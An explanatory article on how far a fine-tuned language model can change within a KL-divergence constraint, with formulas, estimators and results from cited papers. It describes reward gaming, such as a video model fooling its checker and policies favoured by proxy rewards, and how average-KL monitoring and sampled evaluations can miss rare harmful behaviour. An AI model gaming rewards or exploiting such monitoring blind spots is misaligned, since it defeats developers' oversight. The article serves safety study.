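# How much a fine-tuned model can change within a KL constraint

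## What does a KL constraint on a fine-tuned model measure?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting its parameters until it is good at predicting a very large collection of documents, mostly from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on far less data for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. Developers usually want to make this change without damaging the model's other abilities, so many limit how far the model can move from its starting point. They commonly measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. How much a model can change within such a limit depends on what the divergence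 measures.

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which a model generates outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well. A policy, in RL, is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model fits that description if the prompt is the situation and the output is the action. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took this view of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of four texts people would pick, and then used RL to raise the predicted score. Below, the policy is the model in training, and the base model is the frozen copy from which fine-tuning starts and against which developers compare the policy. (Elsewhere "base model"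 often means a model fresh from pretraining, which is narrower.)

### The divergence on one prompt

Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives to output $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the base model's probability. The KL divergence of the policy from the base model on that prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

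The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the fine-tuned model, of the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability for the output divided by the reference model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give every output the same probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Fine-tuning moves the policy to 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The policy's KL divergence from the base model is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or $0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$ nats. A policy that always answers "yes" has a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.693 nats, which is the largest possible for this base model on this prompt.

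### Averaging over prompts, summing over tokens

A constraint on a whole model needs many prompts. The developer chooses a set of them with their frequencies, here the measured distribution $D$, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the upper limit $\varepsilon$ is the KL budget.

Outputs can run to thousands of tokens, and nobody can sum over all possible ones. The chain rule makes the quantity manageable. A language model's probability for a whole output is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Hold the earlier tokens fixed, average over the next one, and each term of the sum becomes a KL divergence between two next-token distributions:

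$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The left side is the sequence KL, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the per-token KL. For a fixed per-token KL, the sequence KL grows with length. A per-token KL of 0.01 nats gives a sequence KL of 0.24 nats over 24 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. The beginnings $y_{<t}$ in the formula are sampled from the policy, so if the two models disagree sharply only after an opening sentence that the policy almost never produces, that adds almost nothing to the total.

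### Choices behind a reported number

A figure such as "10 nats" means little until one knows what the developer compared with what.

A KL constraint measures how far a model has moved from a chosen reference model, which is often not the pretrained model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by training GPT-3 on demonstrations from human contractors before starting RL. The KL penalty compares the RL policy with the demonstration-trained model, so it doesn't measure how much the demonstrations had already changed GPT-3. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier RL checkpoint. A developer who switches to a newer checkpoint restarts the measurement from zero.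 KL divergence can also be used to train a model to imitate others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes training one student model to minimise a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten specialist teachers. Those teachers had themselves gone through RL, so a small value doesn't show that the student is close to the pretrained model.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. Lambert points out that it is not a true distance, although practitioners call it "KL distance". The form above, with the policy first, is called reverse KL. It is large when the policy puts substantial probability on outputs that are unlikely under the base model. Forward KL puts the base model first and is large when the policy puts little probability on outputs that the base model often gives. In the yes/no example, the policy at 0.9 has a reverse KL of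 0.368 nats and a forward KL of 0.511. For the policy that always answers "yes", reverse KL is 0.693 and forward KL is infinite. RL penalties use reverse KL, while some research on forgetting reports forward KL. A bound on one does not in general bound the other.

The prompts vary even more between projects. For their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from a corpus of books. The RL stage of InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI, from a dataset that was over 96% English. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. The definition of KL does not imply any relationship between its values on these different sets.

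RL code estimates the KL divergence by having the policy generate outputs to training prompts, running both models over the generated tokens, and adding up the differences in log-probability. The estimate has sampling error because it comes from a finite sample. Efficient systems also generate a large batch of outputs and then update the policy several times, so the outputs come from a slightly older copy of the policy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects for this by weighting each token's estimate by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older copy.

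Training with "KL regularisation" may also minimise something other than the KL divergence that a developer logs. Some recipes subtract the KL estimate from the reward, while others add it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser reduces directly. Shah and colleagues showed that, for outputs sampled from the current policy, subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient for sequence KL. If the same log-ratio is added to the loss instead, its gradient averages to zero, so the KL term exerts no systematic pull towards the base model. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that scores each output against others for the same prompt, adds a different estimator to the loss. The gradient of that estimator is biased, though training with it stayed stable in their experiments.

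The meaning of a KL limit also depends on whether it applies to the whole sequence or to each token. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for sequence KLs of 6 and 10 nats on 24-token continuations, which is about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. Ten nats over a 1,000-token answer would be 0.01 nats per token, a far smaller average change.

### Penalty, budget and target

Few RL recipes impose a budget. Most subtract a KL penalty from the objective:

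$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the typical form for training on human preferences; the model usually receives the reward at the end of the output and the penalty at each token.

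A budget forbids any average divergence above $\varepsilon$, whereas a penalty allows any finite divergence if the reward is high enough. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on the base model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 that they used for summaries of news articles, the penalty for ten nats of divergence equaled one standard deviation of reward. At the 0.03 that they used for Reddit posts, the same penalty corresponded to 33 nats. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, so a reader can't tell from $\beta$ alone how far a model has moved. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences.

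One can write down the policy that maximises the penalised objective exactly. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Substituting this into the objective turns the bracket into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the base model's distribution with each probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

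If "yes" has a reward of 1 and "no" has a reward of 0 in the earlier example, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ answers "yes" 73% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. At $\beta = 0.455$, the best policy is the earlier one that answers "yes" 90% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.368 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy answers "yes" more than 99.99% of the time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that the penalty changes which policy is optimal, as well as slowing the policy's change. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, however varied the base model was. The penalized target changes the probabilities of the base model's possible outputs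 but rules none of them out. It treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, and Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the parameters that reproduces the target. In an experiment with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that their policies still fell well short of the optimum after two million training continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap.

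Ziegler and colleagues used a feedback controller to set $\beta$ in runs that had to be comparable. At each update, the controller computes the relative error $g = K/K^* - 1$, where $K$ is the current divergence and $K^*$ is the target, and clips $g$ to the range $[-0.2, 0.2]$. It then multiplies $\beta$ by $1 + g/10$.

If the target is 10 nats and the current value is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%, the most it can in one update. If the current value is 9, $\beta$ falls by 1%. At 2% per update, $\beta$ takes about 35 updates to double, so the KL can stay above the target for a while. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which implements the method, a KL below the target lowers the coefficient and lets the model diverge further. The controller keeps relaxing the penalty until the KL reaches the target,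 whereas under a KL budget the policy can stay well below the limit.

### Who still uses the penalty

In RL from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, most implementations still include the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook. The coefficient is usually small and fixed. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which did better under a weaker penalty. *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, reports a fixed 0.05 in the current version of open-instruct, a public training library. TRL, another such library, no longer includes the adaptive controller.

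Practice varies on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common $\beta$ for these tasks, but several recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large open model, removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted the penalty because the policy and a reference model did not fit together in the memory of two GPUs.

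Measured gains from dropping the KL term look modest. In *AGPO* (2026), which introduces a variant of group-based RL, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 30.1% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition on the first attempt with $\beta = 0$, and 28.5% with $\beta = 0.001$. *AGPO* kept $\beta = 0$, although performance declined noticeably when training ran to hundreds of steps. Lambert reports a similar result for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and his team settled on zero.

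Other published recipes keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies its strength by domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* reports RL settings for its specialist models "closely aligned" with that earlier work, which suggests but does not confirm that it uses the penalty the same way. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls the constraint essential for video generators. When the researchers removed it early in training, the model could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the automatic checker.

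Lambert attributes the shift to checkable rewards being much harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. That seems plausible for mathematics but less so for the video case. It also concerns only the quality of the reward, so it gives no reason to expect an unpenalised policy to stay near its base model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that at $\beta = 0$ the objective makes no reference to the base model, which can lead to forgetting. Many newer recipes do limit the divergence between the policy and the slightly older copy that generated its training outputs. This keeps individual updates reliable, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. Developers can also log the divergence from the base model without penalising it. Lambert shows one run with $\beta = 0$ in which this divergence rises and then fluctuates, and he treats a very large value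 as a likely sign of a bug or a broken model.

### Prompts with no weight

Written out as a sum, the constrained quantity is

$$\sum_x D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

A prompt that is absent from the measured distribution has $D(x) = 0$, so its term in the sum is zero however the policy responds to it. A very rare prompt has a term close to zero unless the divergence on it is enormous. For InstructGPT, the sum ran over customers' prompts, and the team added a separate term on pretraining text to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks. A larger $\beta$ or a smaller $\varepsilon$ constrains the same sum more tightly but adds no new prompts to it. Even a budget of zero nats only requires the policy to match the base model on the measured prompts, and its outputs on all other prompts can be anything.

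## How much can behaviour change at a small average KL?

A policy can also change a great deal on prompts in the measured distribution. The constraint applies to KL averaged over prompts and over the outputs to each prompt, and developers often divide it by the number of tokens as well. The average can therefore stay small despite a large change on a few prompts, outputs or tokens, if the fine-tuned and original models agree on most of the others.

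### The cost of changing one outcome

Start with one prompt and one kind of behaviour, such as complying with a request that the base model usually refuses. Let $A$ be the set of outputs that show the behaviour. The base model produces an output in $A$ with probability $p$, and the policy does so with probability $q$. Splitting the KL sum into outputs inside and outside $A$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_{0,A}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\bar A}\,\|\,\pi_{0,\bar A}).$$

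Here $\pi_A$ is the policy's distribution over outputs given that the output is in $A$, $\pi_{\bar A}$ is its distribution given that the output is not, and the base model's versions carry a 0. The last two terms are KL divergences, so they can't be negative. The least KL at which a policy can move the behaviour from $p$ to $q$ is therefore

$$c(p,q) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

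A policy reaches this minimum by multiplying the probability of every output in $A$ by $q/p$ and of every other output by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. The best policy under a KL penalty has this form when the reward depends only on whether the output is in $A$.

| Probability under the base model | Probability under the policy | Least KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 3.82 |
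| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 6.21 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 4.61 |

If the base model shows a behaviour with probability $p$, making that behaviour certain requires a KL of at least $\ln(1/p)$, so each tenfold decrease in $p$ adds only 2.3 nats. Ten nats, the larger of the two targets that Ziegler and colleagues set for 24-token continuations, is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it once in 22,000 outputs. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the reward, which the next section discusses.

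Removing a behaviour that the base model shows with probability $p$ requires a reverse KL of at least $\ln(1/(1-p))$. That is 0.69 nats for something the base model does half the time, and almost nothing for something it rarely does. In an extreme case from *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in a game where the system prompt contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it. The base model's leak probability on the worst held-out prompt was around 0.07, and training lowered it by about 40 orders of magnitude. By the formula, that change requires at least 0.07 nats on such a prompt, and a fall to one in a million would have required almost exactly as much. (The trained policy also changed in other ways, so its actual divergence was larger.) The required divergence is this small only for reverse KL, because forward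 KL grows without limit as $q$, the fine-tuned model's probability of the behaviour, approaches zero.

A very small KL on a single prompt limits how much the probability of any behaviour can change in absolute terms. By Pinsker's inequality, $|q-p| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so at 0.01 nats no behaviour can become more or less likely by more than about 7 percentage points. But the relative change can still be very large. At the same KL, a behaviour with a base probability of one in a million can rise to about 0.0016, which increases the expected number of occurrences in a million replies to that prompt from one to roughly 1,600. If a single occurrence does harm, this increase matters more than the small change in percentage points.

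### A few tokens can carry most of the divergence

Suppose a developer reports a sequence KL of 20 nats on replies of 2,000 tokens, or 0.01 nats per token. If every position had exactly that divergence, no next-token probability would move by more than 7 percentage points. Within the same total, the fine-tuned model could instead be certain to choose five tokens that the base model would each have chosen with probability 0.02. Each of those changes uses 3.9 nats, and the other 1,995 positions would stay the same.

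Five tokens can matter because of the chain rule, which makes the KL divergence over a whole reply the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with both models given the same preceding tokens. Suppose the first word of a reply settles whether the model refuses or complies. Raising the probability of the complying word from 0.01 to 0.9 adds 3.82 nats, or 0.0019 nats per token over 2,000 tokens. From the second word on, the policy can copy the base model's next-token probabilities exactly and add nothing to the divergence, even though the resulting text has little in common with the refusal the base model would usually have written. If the policy learns to write 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the per-token KL halves with no change in the decision.

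*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, provides the best evidence of what happens in practice in RL on checkable problems. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions of the same model. One was trained with DAPO, a recipe that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in token probabilities than usual, and the other with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. The RL models attempted each problem 32 times, using problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. At each token of each solution, the team computed the next-token distributions of the base model and the RL model that wrote the solution, given the same preceding text.

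They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Under DAPO it was near zero at more than 83% of positions, and under SimpleRL at more than 98%. These are percentages of positions, not of total KL. The divergence was also near zero at most positions on other models and datasets. The KL is probably even more concentrated than the Jensen–Shannon figures suggest, because a position with a KL of 7 nats has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.69.

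Divergence was highest on average near the start of a solution, where the model picks an approach, and rose again slightly at the end, though individual solutions varied a lot. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence. A list of words therefore could not be used to locate the high-divergence positions.

Most of the changes also required little KL according to the event-cost formula. At positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, the RL model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Raising a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 takes 1.15 nats, whereas raising it from 0.0005 to 0.9 takes 6.5 nats. However, DAPO sometimes changed choices the base model had been confident about, while SimpleRL mostly changed uncertain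 ones.

Not all fine-tuning produces this sparsity. When the team compared the same base model with a version trained to imitate example solutions, they found many more positions with high divergence throughout the response.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

The Qwen team tested whether the changes at these few positions were more than cosmetic. They let one model write a solution, but wherever the divergence between the two models exceeded a threshold, they drew the next token from the other model. The first model then continued from that token. They capped the number of swaps and measured accuracy at each cap. The counts below exclude swaps where both models would have produced the same token.

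| Problems | RL recipe | Direction of swap | Swaps per response (share of tokens) | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL tokens into base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base tokens into RL model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL tokens into base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
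| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base tokens into RL model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL tokens into base model | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base tokens into RL model | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL tokens into base model | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base tokens into RL model | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

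With 13 tokens swapped per response, the base model did slightly better on AIME 2025 than the SimpleRL model. Accuracy changed gradually as the cap on swaps rose. No single swap decided the result, but even the first few had a measurable effect.

The forward direction, inserting RL tokens into the base model's solutions, is the better evidence that a small share of tokens accounts for the gain. Inserting base tokens into an RL model's solution could lower accuracy simply because long derivations are fragile, and the team notes that the inserted tokens were mostly plausible ones that a human reader might consider interchangeable. Fragility can't explain why accuracy rises when RL tokens go into the base model's solutions.

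The experiment shows that accuracy can at least triple while the average KL per token stays low, but not that a total of a few nats would be enough. The team reported no KL totals, and 280 swaps is a small share of a response but still a lot of changes. If a token's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.9 at each of just 38 positions, the sequence KL would be around 44 nats. The procedure also runs both models at every token to find the positions worth changing.

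On a much smaller scale, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) had found that a few "critical tokens" dramatically affected whether a small language model learning simple arithmetic got the answer right. An ordinary KL penalty discourages the policy from trying alternatives at those tokens, so the researchers changed the penalty to favour exploration there, which made training more efficient. This change weakens the constraint at the positions where it limits behaviour most.

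### Rare prompts in the average

A policy could diverge from the base model by 50 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and match it on all the others. Its average KL over prompts would be $50/10{,}000 = 0.005$ nats. A divergence of 50 nats is enough for the policy to always produce an output that had a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$ under the base model, so the policy can behave in almost any way on those rare prompts.

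A developer who measures KL on a sample of prompts will probably not see even that. The chance that 1,000 random prompts include none of the affected kind is $0.9999^{1000}$, or 0.905. The estimate is then exactly zero, and so is its apparent standard error, because every sampled prompt gave the same value. If the sample includes one affected prompt, the estimate is 0.05, ten times too high. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer needs about 30,000 prompts. In general, the developer needs about three divided by the frequency of the affected prompts, which is three million if they make up one in a million.

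A deployed model receives far more prompts than any of these samples contain. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation on a million prompts would probably miss every such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. They designed their password game to have this problem. They optimised the wording of adversarial prompts against the base model and made these prompts 0.32% of each set, so a sample of 44 prompts contained none about 87% of the time.

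The average KL limits how common large shifts can be. KL divergence is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the fraction of prompts with a divergence of $k$ nats or more is at most the average divided by $k$. At an average of 0.005 nats, at most one prompt in 200 can have a divergence of 1 nat or more, one in 1,000 can have 5 or more, and one in 10,000 can have 50 or more. These limits apply to the distribution of prompts on which the KL was measured. If users send the affected prompts more often than they appear in that distribution, the average in use is higher by a factor of up to the coverage ratio.

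A limit on the maximum KL over prompts would be a far stronger condition. If no prompt could exceed 0.005 nats, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any behaviour on any prompt could change by at most 5 percentage points. Nobody can compute the maximum over all possible prompts, and the maximum over a sample doesn't limit the KL on prompts outside it. But code that computes the average already has the per-prompt estimates, so recording the highest ones takes little extra work. If only three prompts in a sample of 30,000 were affected, the average would look harmless, but those three would stand out among the highest estimates.

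In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a method for extrapolating to the prompts that a sample misses. It scores each prompt by how close the model comes to a failure, fits a line to the highest scores on a suitable scale, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on eleven models with real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it started with an offensive word. From samples of 44 prompts, the method under-predicted the highest failure probability for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where the method did worst for each model, the median under-prediction was by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. These results concern risk scores rather than KL, but extrapolating KL faces the same obstacle. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores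 on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can recover the scores on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum also prove a related result about prompts. They compare the distributions of risk scores in evaluation and in deployment, and add a rare high-scoring component with weight $2/N$ to the deployment distribution. The score that one prompt in $N$ exceeds then differs between the two distributions by at least $D$, while the KL divergence between them is at most $\frac{3}{N}\ln(1+2e^{D})$. With $N$ equal to a million and $D$ equal to 10, this bound is about 0.00003 nats. So a small KL divergence between evaluation and deployment prompts doesn't limit how much riskier the rare deployment prompts can be either.

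### Estimating KL from sampled outputs

Sampling outputs introduces error too. Shah and colleagues describe the two estimators that RL code most often uses, K1 and K3. For a token that the policy has sampled, let $r$ be the base model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Then

$$K_1 = -\ln r, \qquad K_3 = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

The average of K1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition. K3 adds $r-1$ to K1, which leaves the average unchanged because the mean of $r$ under the policy is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_0(y)/\pi(y) = 1$. Summing either one over an output's tokens gives an unbiased estimate of the sequence KL.

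K1 and K3 differ in variance. K1 is negative whenever the policy samples a token to which it assigns a lower probability than the base model does, and the positive and negative values mostly cancel. K3 is never negative. Suppose the base model answers "yes" half the time and the policy does so 60% of the time, which is a KL of 0.0201 nats. A one-sample K1 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.199, about ten times the KL itself, while K3's is 0.0055. Estimating the KL to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 9,700 samples with K1 and eight with K3. Shah and colleagues say people often prefer K3 because of this lower variance.

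The advantage depends on the two models being close, though. If the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time, the standard deviations are 0.66 for K1 and 0.67 for K3.

K3 also usually underestimates the KL when a policy has nearly eliminated a behaviour. Suppose the policy's probability of "no" falls from 0.5 to one in a million. The true KL is 0.693 nats, and nearly every sample is a "yes", with $r = 0.5$. On those samples K1 is 0.693, which is correct, but K3 is $0.5 - 1 + 0.693 = 0.193$. The remaining 0.5 nats come from the one sample in a million that is a "no", for which K3 is about 500,000. K3 is still unbiased, but a developer with 10,000 samples will get 0.193 about 99% of the time. The relative error is larger for behaviours that were less common in the base model. If the policy eliminates something the base model did 10% of the time, K3 is typically 0.005 nats when the true value is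 0.105. Logging both estimators would reveal the discrepancy, since two unbiased estimates of the same quantity should agree on a large sample.

Researchers can also compute the KL at each sampled position exactly, using the full next-token distributions. This removes the error from sampling the next token but leaves the error from sampling the text before it. *Sparse but Critical* mentions that memory limits often prevent researchers from retrieving probabilities for the full vocabulary.

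K3 is an unbiased estimator of the KL and works well for logging, but it gives a biased gradient when used in training, whether in the reward or in the loss. Shah and colleagues confirmed this on a toy model of binary sequences whose KL and gradient they could calculate exactly. In their language-model runs, using K3 in the reward made training collapse.

### The same model at two different tokens

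Schwarzer and Niekum measured how far their password-game training had moved the model on ordinary user prompts by computing the KL divergence at a single token in each of 256 conversations. Their figures differed by a factor of hundreds depending on where they measured it. Under Qwen3's default prompt format, the first generated token opens a block of private reasoning, which the base model does with probability 0.999. With reasoning switched off, the first token begins the reply.

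| Where they took the reading | Forecast training | Direct risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| First generated token, default format | 0.0064 | 0.95 |
| First token of the reply, reasoning off, long prompts cut at the start | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| First token of the reply, reasoning off, long prompts cut at the end | 1.02 | 2.01 |

"Forecast training", the paper's own method, makes a model's worst failures easier to predict, while "direct risk minimisation" trains the model to leak less. Forecast training appears to have changed the model 149 times less than direct risk minimisation at the first generated token, but it changed the model only 1.8 times less at the first reply token.

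Truncation had a smaller effect, of about a fifth to a quarter. The researchers limited prompts to 512 tokens by cutting from the end. In 30 of the 256 prompts, this removed part of the formatting that marks where the model should begin its reply. The next token on those prompts was no longer the start of a reply, so the average mixed two different measurements. An evaluation script can truncate from the end by default.

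In another experiment, measuring KL at only one token missed a complete failure. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of four sizes on the toxic prompts, with a KL penalty on ordinary prompts at the first generated token. They kept only checkpoints whose KL there was at most 0.7 nats, and those they selected from their own method stayed below about 0.53. At the first reply token, however, the KL was 6.8, 13.2, 14.8 and 10.0 nats. The most likely token there was a pair of asterisks on all 256 test prompts, with an average probability that rounded to 1. By the event-cost formula, a KL of 14.8 nats is enough to make a model always choose a token that the base model would choose about four times in ten million. The researchers generated replies at three of the sizes, and none of those models gave a usable answer to any of 16 ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum report these results and do not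 count the forecast improvements from those runs as evidence.

Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 5 in the largest model did not steadily lower even the penalised KL. A revised recipe worked much better. It moved the penalty to the first reply token, used a tenth of the original weight, and added two limits on how training could change the risk scores. With this recipe, the smallest model had a divergence of 0.052 nats at the reply token and answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Because several things changed at once, the runs don't isolate the effect of moving the penalty.

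### How far do fine-tuned models usually move?

For comparison, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) estimates the divergence for 66 pairs of publicly available models, each a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text. The mean was 1.5 and the standard deviation 3.6, so a few pairs were very far apart. The median was 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for random pairs of any type. Two models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining were about 0.12 apart.

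One bit is 0.693 nats and the texts averaged 972 bytes, so 0.40 bits per byte is about 270 nats per text. Even in the same units, this figure isn't comparable with Ziegler and colleagues' 10 nats, so it doesn't show that typical fine-tuning moves models 27 times further than their RL did.

Kishino and colleagues estimated KL using 10,000 fixed passages from the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, rather than outputs sampled from the fine-tuned models. They computed the log-probability that each model gives to each passage, then subtracted each model's average over passages and each passage's average over models. Half the mean squared difference between two models was their estimate of KL. The estimate is the same in both directions, so it is neither reverse nor forward KL. It would be zero if fine-tuning lowered the log-probability of every passage by the same amount. It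 also measures how models predict existing documents, with no prompt or reply, so a chat model could change its answers completely and still predict encyclopedia articles much as before, or vice versa.

The survey's figures are also a reason for caution about inferring changes in behaviour from the size of the divergence. For a different set of 50 popular models, rounding the parameters to eight bits, a routine way to save memory, produced a median divergence of 0.44 bits per byte. That is slightly more than the median for fine-tuning, even though developers hope rounding will leave behaviour unchanged.

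## Does reward optimisation find bad policies inside the budget?

A small KL budget leaves room for bad policies, but training produces one only if the reward favours it. Rewards often favour bad policies because most are proxies for what the developer wants. RL raises a reward model's score whether or not people would agree with that score. A KL limit may not keep the policy near outputs on which the reward model is accurate, though many developers hope it will. It can fail to do so even when the developer measures KL on the training episodes.

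### A teacher that stops talking

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested a hard KL budget, using Mixtral 8x7B without instruction tuning as the base model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, the RL policy wrote the teacher's lines and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens, so the policy could earn more reward either by drawing more positive replies or by fitting more replies into the transcript.

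The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never started learning. So they built the budget into the network. At each token, the network outputs a new distribution over next tokens and the share of the remaining budget to use. The code mixes this distribution with Mixtral's so that the KL equals that share, samples a token, and subtracts that token's log-ratio from the budget. Over the first half of training, the researchers raised the budget per episode from zero to its final value of 10 or 20 nats.

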